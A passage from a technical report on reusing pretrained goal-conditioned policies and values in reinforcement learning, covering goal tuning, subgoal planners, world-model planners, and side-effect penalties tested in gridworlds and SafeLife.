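The error term ε measures how well goals can reproduce the effects of arbitrary behaviour. For any state and c-step behaviour, the behaviour is compared with that of the goal that comes closest to reproducing it. The difference between the two distributions over the agent's state is measured after each step up to c, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no state in common. ε is a weighted average of these differences for the worst combination of state and behaviour. The last step has a large weight, 37% of the total at γ = 0.99 and c = 100, because everything the agent does afterwards depends on where it ends up.

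The actions don't have to match as long as they lead to the same states. If every behaviour has a goal that triggers it exactly, choosing goals loses nothing compared with choosing actions directly.

To prove the bound, Nachum and colleagues replace every behaviour in the best unrestricted policy with its closest available substitute. This changes the discounted share of time spent in each state by at most 2γε/(1 − γ^c), summed over all states. Multiplying this limit by R_max/(1 − γ) bounds the loss of return.

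The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no agent can earn more than 100. If the agent picks a new goal at every step, C is 19,800, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.005. If it keeps each goal for 100 steps, C falls to 312 and the threshold rises to about 0.32. Keeping goals for longer also tends to raise ε, because the policy then has to reproduce each possible 100-step behaviour using a single goal, even if the behaviour changes course halfway. PTGM's agent learned slowly on the spider task when it kept each goal for only 10 steps. Its final success rate was lower at 500 steps than at 100, probably because it could hardly switch goals within an episode.

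R_max is a factor in the bound, so raising the reward for a missing behaviour increases the possible loss. One behaviour that no goal can imitate may be enough to raise ε to 1, and the theorem then does not rule out the agent losing everything. The actual loss may still be zero, since many tasks don't need that behaviour.

The theorem also concerns the best high-level policy, which training may not find. By the theorem's measure, PTGM's unrestricted goal space is at least as good as any 100 goals from it, yet PTGM worked only when limited to 100 goals. Similarly, when Nachum and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots in mazes, agents whose goals specified the whole observation did much worse than agents with a compact, learned goal space, even though the whole-observation goals lost no information. The low-level policy in those experiments kept learning alongside the high-level one.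 The theorem also covers a frozen policy because it takes Ψ as given, but Yuan and colleagues didn't estimate ε for theirs.

### Tuning a single goal vector

Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, do without a high-level policy. They adjust one goal vector per task and leave the frozen policy's weights alone. Their method, PGT, works as follows:

1. Encode an initial instruction, such as a text or a video clip, as a goal vector, and run the frozen policy with it, typically a few hundred times.
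2. Mark the runs with the highest rewards as preferred and those with the lowest as rejected. People can also do this by eye.
3. Adjust the vector so that the frozen policy becomes more likely to produce the preferred runs and less likely to produce the rejected ones.
4. Repeat with the new vector, for up to three rounds.

Step 3 borrows a loss from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on comparisons between answers. For a preferred run τ⁺ and a rejected run τ⁻, the loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and

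Δ = ln [ P(τ⁺|g) / P(τ⁺|g_ref) ] − ln [ P(τ⁻|g) / P(τ⁻|g_ref) ]

P(τ|g) is the product of the probabilities that the frozen policy assigns to the actions in the run, and g_ref is the vector at the start of the round. If a new vector doubles the probability of the preferred run and halves that of the rejected one, Δ is ln 4, or 1.39, and at β = 0.6 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36.

On an obsidian-mining task, tuning the vector only to imitate preferred runs lowered success from 42% to 18%, while the full loss, which also uses the rejected runs, raised it to 57%.

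In Zhao and colleagues' derivation, a KL-type pull toward the reference vector's behaviour is distinct from the limit imposed by freezing the policy. The ideal distribution over runs has the same exponential form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the reference vector's behaviour as the prior. This pull changes each round because the reference vector does. Usually no vector makes the frozen policy produce the ideal distribution, so PGT looks for the closest distribution the policy can produce, and more rounds don't add to the ones available.

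They tested the method on 17 Minecraft tasks with two frozen policies, STEVE-1 and GROOT, which takes gameplay videos as instructions. They also tested it under changed conditions, such as a different landscape, starting point or tool. The table shows the average improvement relative to each policy's original score.

| Frozen policy | Training conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 72.0% | 73.8% |
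| STEVE-1 | 81.6% | 36.9% |

Relative improvements look large when the original score is low. On one task, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, an improvement of 517%, while its median improvement under training conditions was 34%. STEVE-1's average improvement of 81.6% excludes two tasks on which it never succeeded, before or after tuning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that PGT needs a policy that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there are no preferred runs to learn from. They also excluded tasks with zero success when choosing the benchmark, so the results give little evidence of how often this limitation matters.

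Zhao and colleagues compared PGT with full fine-tuning of GROOT on six of the tasks. Full fine-tuning changes about 86 million weights, while PGT changes 512 numbers. Under training conditions, full fine-tuning did better on three tasks, PGT did better on two, and they tied on one. The largest gap was on a task where full fine-tuning raised success from 31% to 62%, while PGT reached only 45%. Under changed conditions, PGT did better on all six tasks, with a reported overall advantage of 13.4%.

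### Protected skills and protected habits

Zhao and colleagues argue that freezing a policy's weights preserves its general skills, whereas full fine-tuning on a few hundred runs makes it memorise details of the training scenes. The results under changed conditions support this, but the margins were small, such as 26% against 22% and 8% against 6%. With 500 runs per evaluation, either difference could be due to chance. However, PGT led on all six tasks, which would happen only about once in 64 times if the two methods were equally good.

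Changing the weights wasn't always harmful. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reached 11% on obsidian under changed conditions, compared with 8% for PGT. Fine-tuning the full policy on all six tasks at once also beat PGT on three of them, so some of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning probably comes from training on a single task.

Freezing a policy preserves its flaws as well as its skills. If the policy takes the same detour or makes the same clumsy movement under every goal, no choice of goal will remove it. Zhao and colleagues assume in their derivation that the policy's behaviour stays within what pretraining covered, whatever the goal. They call this a safety prior, but it is a lasting bias when a new task requires behaviour outside that range.

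PGT's evaluation recorded only rewards and success rates, which can't reveal shared habits. A related paper, *Task Tokens* (Vainshtein, Rimon and colleagues, 2025), did examine behaviour, using simulated humanoids. Its frozen policy, MaskedMimic, learned from recordings of human movement to pursue goals such as a position for the hand or head. A small network, trained on the task's reward, supplies one extra goal input. Vainshtein and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning all of MaskedMimic and with training a policy from scratch. They also showed about 100 people videos in sets of three and asked which movement looked more human.

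| Task | Success: frozen | Success: fine-tuned | Success: from scratch | Frozen looked more human than fine-tuned | Frozen looked more human than from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 95% | 94% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Walk in a direction | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Walk and face set directions | 89% | 87% | 33% | 90% | 93% |
| Long jump | over 99% | 47% | 62% | 94% | 94% |
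| Strike a target | 77% | 83% | 81% | 85% | 82% |

All three agents had broadly similar success rates on reaching, walking and striking, but the one with the frozen policy moved much more like a person. This difference from an agent that was trained from scratch and also performs well is the kind of evidence needed for the baseline comparison. However, the difference is in style of movement rather than a preference for reachable states, and the study did not test whether the agent would give up reward to keep that style. The frozen policy also coped better than the fine-tuned one when gravity increased, which supports the argument for protecting the pretrained policy.

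Training on reward can still change any behavior that differs between goals. The walking task doesn't require the agent to face a particular direction, and agents with the frozen policy often learned to walk backwards. Vainshtein and colleagues corrected this by adding a fixed goal for the height and orientation of the head.

A penalty can add to the effect of freezing. PULSE, another method in the comparison, reuses skills learned from human movement and also penalizes high-level choices that stray from a prior. Its movements looked more human than those of Task Tokens in 54% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the task, and Vainshtein and colleagues think the penalty is probably why. A larger task reward could weaken the penalty's effect, but it couldn't remove a habit that the frozen policy shows under every goal. An experimenter could look for such habits before training on any task by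 running the frozen policy with many goals and recording what never changes.

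## Planning subgoals with goal-conditioned values

PTGM's high-level policy learns from the task's reward which goals to give its frozen policy. A planner instead searches for these goals, so it needs no further training when the final goal changes. It looks for a chain of subgoals between the current state and the final goal, and scores each link with the pretrained value of getting from one state to the next. The policy then pursues the first subgoal of the best chain.

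If the pretrained values were perfect, the search would add nothing. In a deterministic environment where V(s,g) = γ^d and d is the temporal distance, a chain's value is the product of its links' values. Going through a subgoal can't be shorter than the shortest path, so no chain can have a higher value than V(s,g). Planning helps because learned values and policies are usually more accurate over short distances. At γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away should have a value of 0.37. A network trained on few pairs that far apart might output 0.05, but if it correctly values each of four 25-step links at 0.78, their product is 0.37.

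### How LEAP scores a chain

*Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) introduced LEAP (Latent Embeddings for Abstracted Planning), a planner that uses a value function with a deadline. V(s,g,t) is minus the policy's expected distance from g after it starts in state s and tries to reach g for t steps. A value of zero means the policy is expected to reach g by the deadline, and −3 means it is expected to end up 3 units away.

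For K subgoals g1, …, gK and a final goal g, LEAP collects the values of all the links in a feasibility vector:

[ V(s,g1,t1), V(g1,g2,t2), …, V(gK,g,tK+1) ]

The planner looks for subgoals that bring the miss on every link close to zero, and it scores a chain by its worst link. Adding up the misses worked less well. Suppose one chain misses by 3 units on each of four links, while another has three perfect links and misses by 8 on the fourth because of a wall. The second chain has the smaller sum, 8 against 12, but the policy can't complete its last link.

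When states are images, the search has a further problem. Three small images contain over 10,000 numbers, and almost no setting of those numbers looks like a real scene. LEAP therefore searches over short codes z, 16 numbers per image, from a variational autoencoder. This network learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them, and its training pushes the codes as a whole toward a standard bell curve p(z). The planner minimises

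(size of the worst miss) − λ · [ln p(z1) + … + ln p(zK)]

The second term penalises codes that are improbable under the bell curve, since these tend to decode into unrealistic images.

LEAP optimises the chain of subgoals with the cross-entropy method. In the image tasks, it samples 1,000 chains, fits a Gaussian to the best 5% and samples again, for 15 rounds. This method found better chains than gradient-based methods did. When the time for the first subgoal runs out, LEAP replans from the agent's current state with one fewer subgoal.

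### What planning added

Nasiriany and colleagues compared LEAP with giving the same policy only the final goal. In one task, an agent inside a U-shaped wall had to move away from its goal to get around the wall. In another, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. Without subgoals, the policy performed poorly on both tasks, but three planned subgoals, 25 steps apart, greatly improved its performance.

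In the pushing task, LEAP brought the average final puck distance below 10 cm after 400,000 training steps. The next best method, the same kind of policy trained for the full 100-step horizon, needed five times as many training steps. In another task, a four-legged robot had to walk around a long wall. LEAP reached the goal using 11 subgoals, and none of the other methods tested reached it. LEAP and the unaided policy use identical weights, so LEAP's gain over that policy comes entirely from better goals.

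A planner that searched directly over image pixels did much worse. It found images that scored well as subgoals but didn't correspond to any possible state. Searching many candidates makes such errors likely, because the highest score often belongs to an overestimate. If 1,000 candidates all have a true value of 0.5 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.82. Without a realism term, a planner can therefore favor states that the agent has never seen and may be unable to reach.

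The realism term has the opposite effect. For a standard bell curve, −ln p(z) is half the squared distance of z from the origin, plus a constant. With λ = 0.1, which LEAP used for the walking robot, moving one subgoal's code from the origin to a distance of 3 adds a penalty of 0.45, the same as increasing the worst miss by 0.45 units. Raising λ made the subgoals more typical but the links less feasible, and the policy performed best at an intermediate λ.

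LEAP does not reward arriving before the deadline. If two routes meet every deadline equally well, the realism term makes the agent take the one with the more typical codes. It would keep doing so as long as the value function and the autoencoder stay fixed. This preference follows from the objective, but the experiments measured how close the agents got to their goals and did not test for this preference.

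Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, later reimplemented LEAP for walking robots in mazes. After a million training steps, it succeeded less often on more distant goals. Their own method, RIS, uses subgoals only during training. A second network proposes a state w about halfway between the current state s and the goal g by minimising the larger of |V(s,w)| and |V(w,g)|, and a KL penalty keeps the policy's actions for g close to its actions for w. The trained agent needs no planner and kept succeeding at the distances where LEAP got worse. RIS also needs a constraint that keeps the proposed subgoals close to familiar states. Without it, the subgoals strayed far from the true midpoints and the agent failed on the hardest maze task.

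*Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) avoids unrealistic subgoals by choosing them from the replay buffer, which stores states the agent has already visited. These states form the nodes of a graph, the pretrained value function estimates the length of each link, and a shortest-path search finds a chain of subgoals. The planner therefore can't propose an arrangement that is missing from the buffer. In *Planning to Practice* (2022), Fang, Yin and colleagues consider independent draws from a buffer unlikely to produce useful plans when a scene contains several objects, because the objects can be arranged in so many ways.

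### Practising the planned route

Planning to Practice (PTP) uses planned subgoals to collect data for fine-tuning the policy. Fang and colleagues pretrained a policy and value function with IQL on demonstrations of short tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. They had 4,000 demonstrations in simulation and 2,344 on a real robot. Each target task required several of these skills in the right order, and no demonstration showed the whole sequence. For example, the robot had to slide away a can that blocked a drawer before it could open the drawer.

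A generator network receives the current state and a random code z, and proposes a state that the robot could reach some steps later. It learns from pairs of states in the same demonstration, so it proposes the kinds of change that demonstrators produced. Feeding each proposal back into the generator produces a chain of subgoals that extends beyond the length of any demonstration. PTP starts with subgoals 60 steps apart, then fills in the gaps with subgoals 30 and 15 steps apart. The policy pursues each subgoal until the robot reaches it or time runs out. It trains on both the demonstrations and its own attempts.

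The table gives success rates before and after this practice. GCP is an earlier method that predicts the states between the start and the goal, and its results in the table use the same kind of pretrained policy.

| Task | PTP | GCP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, first task | 53% → 85% | – |
| Simulation, second task | 22% → 60% | – |
| Simulation, third task | 36% → 49% | – |
| Real robot, task A | 12.5% → 62.5% | 12.5% → 0% |
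| Real robot, task B | 75% → 100% | 50% → 75% |
| Real robot, task C | 25% → 50% | 25% → 12.5% |

The simulated agents practised for 300,000 steps, and the real robot for 10,000, or about 80 full-length attempts per task. The real robot's success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests as few as eight trials each, so the improvement on task C may be two extra successes. The simulated results are averages over three training runs.

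On the real robot, the pretrained policy never succeeded when given only the final goal image. In simulation, success was roughly 0% to 30% after fine-tuning without subgoals or with subgoals from LEAP or GCP. The plan evidently made practice productive, because even a failed attempt at a nearby subgoal produced data from the relevant part of the task.

Fang and colleagues attribute part of the initial failure to the transitions between skills. The robot may be able to open a drawer from the arm positions in the demonstrations, but moving the can leaves its arm somewhere else. A transition can therefore be hard for the pretrained policy but become easy with practice. IQL continues to train the value function along with the policy, so the transition's estimated value should rise too. This is an inference, because the experiments measured success rather than these values.

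### When feasibility changes the destination

LEAP fixes the end of the chain at the true goal, so its feasibility scores can affect only the route. A bad score may send the agent on a detour or make it fail, but it can't make the planner choose a different goal. PTP relaxes this slightly. Its planner minimises

‖ŝ_K − g‖ − Σ over links of [ η1 · V(ŝ_i−1, ŝ_i) + η2 · ln p(z_i) ]

where ŝ_K is the last state of the plan. If the final link looks too difficult, the plan can stop short of g, and the policy then pursues ŝ_K instead of the goal image.

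With the published settings, the value term can't move the destination far. The reward is −1 for each step before arrival, so at γ = 0.99 no value is below −100. Since η1 = 0.001, eight links can add at most 0.8 to the planning objective. That is less than the 2 units, on the same scale, within which the policy counts as having reached a goal during training. The realism term also pulls toward typical transitions.

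When a planner weighs feasibility against a task reward, it also has to choose the destination. Suppose one destination has a reward of 1 and is reached through two links with values of 0.9 each. Another has a reward of 1.5 and link values of 0.9 and 0.5.

| Destination | Reward | Value of the chain | Reward × chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.675 |

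The planner takes the lesser prize. In the price test, it would switch only when the unfamiliar destination's reward exceeded 1.8.

Multiplying rewards by chain values gives the right expected value if each link value is the true discounted chance of success and the policy arrives at each subgoal in the state that the next link assumes. Other ways of combining the scores can distort the choice even when every link value is correct:

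- A planner might add the logarithm of the chain value to the reward. The familiar destination then scores 0.79 and the unfamiliar one 0.70. Multiplying both rewards by ten reverses the order, though it shouldn't affect the decision.
- Judging a chain by its weakest link favours long sequences of familiar steps. Ten links of 0.9 would beat two links of 0.8, although the long chain succeeds only 35% of the time and the short one 64%. LEAP avoids this particular problem because all the chains it compares have the same number of links.
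- A planner might reject every chain with a link below some threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, it would never choose the unfamiliar destination, whatever the reward.

### Correct estimate or bias

Whether the planner is right to take the lesser prize depends on the reason for the 0.5. If the last link crosses a bridge that is open half the time regardless of what the agent does, the planner is right, and a fully trained agent without pretraining would make the same choice.

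The network may also have output 0.5 because it was trained on few attempts at this link, even though the policy would succeed 90% of the time. The unfamiliar destination would then be worth 1.5 × 0.81 = 1.215, and choosing the familiar one would lose a third of the available return. Raising the link's value from 0.5 to just above 0.6 would be enough to make the planner switch.

Even if 0.5 is accurate for the current policy, it may be too low for the policy after practice. The familiar destination is then the right choice for a single attempt, but not for an agent that will make many. Suppose 30 practice attempts would raise the link's value to 0.9. Each practice attempt loses at most 0.135 of expected reward, or about 4 in total. Each later attempt gains 0.405, so about ten of them make up the loss. A planner that always chooses the highest current score won't start practising. Like the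 greedy learner in the two-exit example, it would show a lasting bias that comes from an exploration prior.

PTP breaks this cycle because the experimenter fixes the hard goal, so the robot has to practise the difficult link even if its feasibility score is poor. If the planner could choose between goals, the same scores that guide practice could steer the robot away from the tasks that most need practice.

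An experimenter can tell the cases apart by having the agent attempt the doubtful link, say, 40 times while it continues to train. If it succeeds on nearly every attempt from the start, the estimate was wrong. If its success rate starts near half and climbs, the estimate was right at first but went out of date. If the rate stays near half, the cause may be chance in the environment or a policy that has stopped learning. Having a baseline trained from scratch attempt the same link would help to separate these two causes.

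Discounting adds another possible bias. At γ = 0.99, a link value of 0.5 might describe a journey that always succeeds but takes 69 steps. If the new task has a discount factor of 0.999, that journey should lose only 7% of the reward. If the 0.9 links also describe journeys that always succeed, each taking about 10 steps, the familiar destination would be worth 0.98 and the unfamiliar one 1.39. A planner that kept the pretrained values would still choose the familiar one. More practice wouldn't correct this, because the values would already be accurate for the old discount factor.

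### World models with a learned cost-to-go

Some planners from 2026 search over actions rather than subgoals. They use a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and apply a goal-conditioned value only to the last predicted state. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) introduces one such planner, Reinforced Planning. Its first version, RP1, combines a frozen world model with a critic that estimates the cost-to-go, the number of steps left to the goal.

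RP1 begins with a plan of 25 actions, all zero. The world model predicts where the plan leads, and the critic estimates the cost-to-go from there. The gradient of this estimate indicates how changing each action would change it. A small network takes the plan, the estimate and the gradient, and outputs an improved plan. RP1 repeats this eight times. Including the first evaluation, it simulates nine futures per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest conventional planner, which uses the cross-entropy method.

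Many such planners score a future by the straight-line distance from the predicted state to the goal in the world model's internal space. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction doesn't make this distance meaningful. Stretching one axis of the space and adjusting the prediction rule to match leaves the predictions equally accurate, but it can reverse which of two goals appears closer.

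The table shows success rates with LeWorldModel, one of the two world models. The first two columns use the cross-entropy method, one with each way of scoring. TwoRoom is a navigation task with a doorway, Reacher involves moving a two-part arm into a given position, and Cube is a robot-arm task from *OGBench*. The step counts measure how far away the goal is.

| Task | Straight-line distance | Learned cost-to-go | RP1 |
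|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13% | 73% | 99% |
| Reacher, 25 steps | 99% | 88% | 100% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74% | 80% | 93% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58% | 78% | 85% |

The learned cost-to-go helped most in TwoRoom, where the wall makes straight-line distance misleading. In Reacher, it made the conventional planner worse. The Cube scores are inflated because an arm that did nothing succeeded 56% of the time at 25 steps and 45% at 100.

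RP1's critic learns from recorded trajectories, but its training favours the shortest paths the data support over the average ones. A slow data-collecting policy should therefore distort the critic less than it distorts the countdown that Ghasemipour and colleagues used as a reward. The planner still can't stray far from the data, because it keeps every action within 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated actions, whatever the reward.

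In the Cube failures that Sommer and Schilling inspected, the world model overestimated what the gripper could do. It predicted that the cube would attach to the gripper after missed grasps, and RP1 planned accordingly. They ran the planner in the simulator, added the episodes to the training data, and retrained both the world model and the planner. Success at 25 steps rose from 93% to 95% with LeWorldModel and from 85% to 93% with PLDM. A second round did not help LeWorldModel further. Retraining on the planner's own episodes readily corrects overestimates but may leave underestimates in place, as with the doubtful link above.

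Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, also learn a cost-to-go on top of LeWorldModel, but they use it to train a policy and do no planning when the agent acts. Their method, DTRC, learns a distance d that can differ between the outward and return journeys. The policy imitates recorded actions, with a weight that depends on

d(s,g) − [1 + d(s′,g)]

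If a step reduces the estimated distance from 12 to 10, this difference is 1 and the action gets a weight of e, or 2.7. If the distance rises to 13, the difference is −2 and the weight is 0.14.

Adding the learned distance to plain imitation raised success from 68% to 100% on Reacher and from 91% to 97% on Cube. On six other *OGBench* tasks, DTRC averaged 46% for goals 25 recorded steps away, little better than the other methods at 43% to 45%. For goals 100 steps away, it averaged 19%, compared with 11% for the best alternative, which planned with LeWorldModel. In one maze, however, DTRC achieved only 11%, compared with 29% for plain imitation. The reported variation covers test episodes but not repeated training runs, so the small differences are uncertain.

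DTRC also trains on actions that its own policy proposes, if they score better than the recorded actions under the learned distance. A filter discards proposals that are too unlike the recorded behaviour. When Yuan and colleagues removed this filter on four tasks, success fell by at most 3 percentage points and stayed at 100% on two of them. They kept a second filter, which discards actions whose outcomes several learned models disagree about.

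The tasks used to test LEAP, PTP, RP1 and DTRC all give the agent a goal to reach, and none offers a larger reward at a destination with a lower feasibility score. The results therefore can't show whether these planners would give up a larger reward for a destination they reach more reliably. RP1 would be easy to adapt for such a test, since its planner can in principle minimise any objective the critic supplies. The experimenter could offer different rewards for two cube positions, one common in the demonstrations and one rare, and compare the planner's choices before and after practice on both.

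## Rewarding an agent for keeping states reachable

The planners in the last section used goal values to choose a route, and any preference for reachable states was a by-product. Some designers write that preference into the reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for the states it can still reach, to prevent side effects such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. A designer can't list everything the agent should leave alone, but a broken vase rules out every later task that needs it. Rewarding the agent for being able to do later tasks therefore protects the vase without the designer having to list it.

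### The future-task reward

In every state s, the agent receives the task reward plus

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ over goals i of F(i) · V(s,g_i)

V(s,g_i) is the optimal goal-conditioned value, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. F(i) is the probability that goal i will be the next task, and Krakovna and colleagues make every possible state equally likely to be that goal. The weight β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise.

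For an episode of N steps, the discounted values of D add up to exactly 1:

(1 − γ) + γ(1 − γ) + … + γ^(N−1)(1 − γ) + γ^N = 1

The total auxiliary return is therefore β times a weighted average of how reachable the goals were during the task. It can't exceed β, and the agent gains nothing just by making the task last longer.

Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, each ten steps away, and γ = 0.99, so each goal has a value of 0.904. One route to the task's reward includes an irreversible step that makes four goals unreachable, which lowers the average value to 0.543 for the rest of the episode. The agent will take that step only if it brings at least 0.36β more task reward than the alternative. The table gives this threshold for other steps.

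| Effect of the step | Average value afterwards | Extra task reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals become 20 steps away | 0.870 | 0.035β |
| One goal lost | 0.814 | 0.09β |
| Four goals lost | 0.543 | 0.36β |
| All ten goals lost | 0 | 0.90β |

Training would correct a critic's starting values, but it doesn't reduce how much task reward the agent will give up to keep states reachable, because the agent earns the auxiliary reward in every episode. Ordinary fine-tuning has no average over goals in its objective unless someone adds one, so it wouldn't keep that amount at 0.36β.

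Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its task. If the task gives a reward of 1 and can't be done without losing the four goals, the agent won't do it when β is above about 2.8. Of the values they tried (0.3, 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 1,000), they would therefore choose β = 1.

An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state, which is the formula with the start as the single goal. Its weakness is that the agent can lose this reward only once. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette can no longer restore the starting state, so it loses no more reward by setting the kitchen on fire. With many goals, the fire reduces the reward far more than breaking the eggs does.

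### An incentive to interfere

The agent earns the auxiliary reward for states that stay reachable, whether or not its own actions put them at risk. For example, if a person is about to eat some food, that will make every future task involving the food impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away.

Krakovna and colleagues define this problem by setting the task reward to zero, so that the agent earns only the auxiliary reward. If any policy then earns more than a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive. This is a theoretical version of the fourth test of a lasting bias, in which the experimenter removes the reward and watches where the agent goes.

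Their smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from the first to the second and can't return, but the agent can prevent this. Both states are reachable from the first, but only one is reachable from the second. The agent benefits from preventing the change unless the second state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first to be the next goal, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. If both are equally likely, the agent gains 0.49β by interfering, so it would give up that much task reward to do so.

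The remedy is to count only what would have been reachable anyway. Alongside the real agent, the method imagines a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps. A future goal now pays only when both agents have reached it. If outcomes are certain, the value becomes

min[ V(s,g_i), V(s′,g_i) ]

where s′ is the reference agent's state. Since this can never exceed V(s′,g_i), no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy does, and the incentive to interfere disappears. In the ten-goal example, if two of the four goals would have been lost by default, the irreversible step costs only 0.18β.

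The baseline also changes where the agent prefers to be. In the five-cell corridor described earlier, the plain average draws the agent to the middle. If the agent starts at one end and the baseline is staying put, the filtered average at γ = 0.9 is 0.819 at the start and 0.781 in the middle. The agent is now drawn to the state where doing nothing would have left it, rather than to well-connected states.

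This makes the choice of baseline important, and Krakovna and colleagues leave it to the designer. The proof no longer holds when outcomes are random. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits, the agent should let the vase break on exactly those visits and avoid breaking it on the others. To do this, the agent must know what would have happened on each visit, which is hard to determine outside a simulator.

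Some methods reset the baseline at every step, comparing the agent's action with doing nothing at that step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses this stepwise baseline so that the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for a single action. Krakovna and colleagues show how this baseline can fail. An agent opens its front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close it.

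Running the baseline from the start of the episode solves this but can make the agent undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. By default the vase would have broken, so after collecting the reward the agent has an incentive to put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for the vase being intact rather than for lifting it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) relates the main open problems of such methods to basic design decisions.

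### Gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one cell at a time. In one, a dish of sushi travels along a belt toward a person who will eat it, and taking the dish counts as interference. In another, a vase stands on the shortest path. In a third, a box blocks the way, and the agent can push it to the side or into a corner, where it stays forever. The other two worlds contain coins to collect and boxes that the agent can wedge against walls to save time.

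The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode at the end of training. "Exact" agents used a separate value for every pair of states, while "learned" agents used the kind of network that Schaul and colleagues introduced.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
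| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agents give unusually clear evidence of a lasting bias. Each one converged to the best policy for its total reward, and the agents with and without the auxiliary reward both completed the task. They differed in the route they took and in what they left behind, which can't be seen from success rates alone. The grid search over β also tests how the agent's choices depend on the size of the task reward, because multiplying β by ten has the same effect on those choices as dividing the task reward by ten.

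The learned agents were less reliable, but they still did better than agents with no auxiliary reward on all four side-effect tasks. Their network learned during the task rather than in pretraining, and it drew its goals from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins, so larger problems need a learned value. A pretrained goal-conditioned value could serve as that value, but its errors would enter the reward. If it underestimated how well goals could be reached from unfamiliar states, the agent would give up task reward to avoid those states, even when entering them would not put any goal out of reach.

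### One learned value in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, work with a related method, attainable utility preservation. It penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue other rewards:

r(s,a) − λ · average over i of | Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,nothing) |

Q_i(s,a) is the return the agent could get under an auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and "nothing" is the action of standing still. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so the agent gets no reward for acquiring new abilities. An action the agent can easily reverse incurs only a small penalty. For example, if two states are at most five steps apart in each direction and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best achievable returns from them differ by at most 4.7 at γ = 0.97, where the maximum possible return is 33.3.

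The tests used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Its reward doesn't depend on what happens to fragile patterns of green cells. The side-effect score measures how far these green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

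Listing every reachable state is hopeless here, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward that nobody designed. Training went as follows:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. A Q-function learned to maximise this reward for a million steps.
3. With the Q-function frozen, a new agent trained on the task and the penalty for 3.9 million steps in most tasks, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

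The resulting Q-function isn't goal-conditioned, but the procedure is similar to the reuse discussed in this report because a value function learned without the task then influences the agent's behaviour in it. The table compares these agents with agents trained with the same algorithm but without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easier levels | 28% | higher |
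| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells, new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Agents trained with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the initial state, often caused fewer side effects but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned nothing. All the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, and results varied with the set of levels.

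Surprisingly, one arbitrary value protects patterns it was never trained to protect. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the best achievable return for many rewards, so almost any one of them is enough to detect the damage. They couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one. They also speculate that the penalty helped the agents learn faster, as reward shaping would, though the penalty isn't potential-based.

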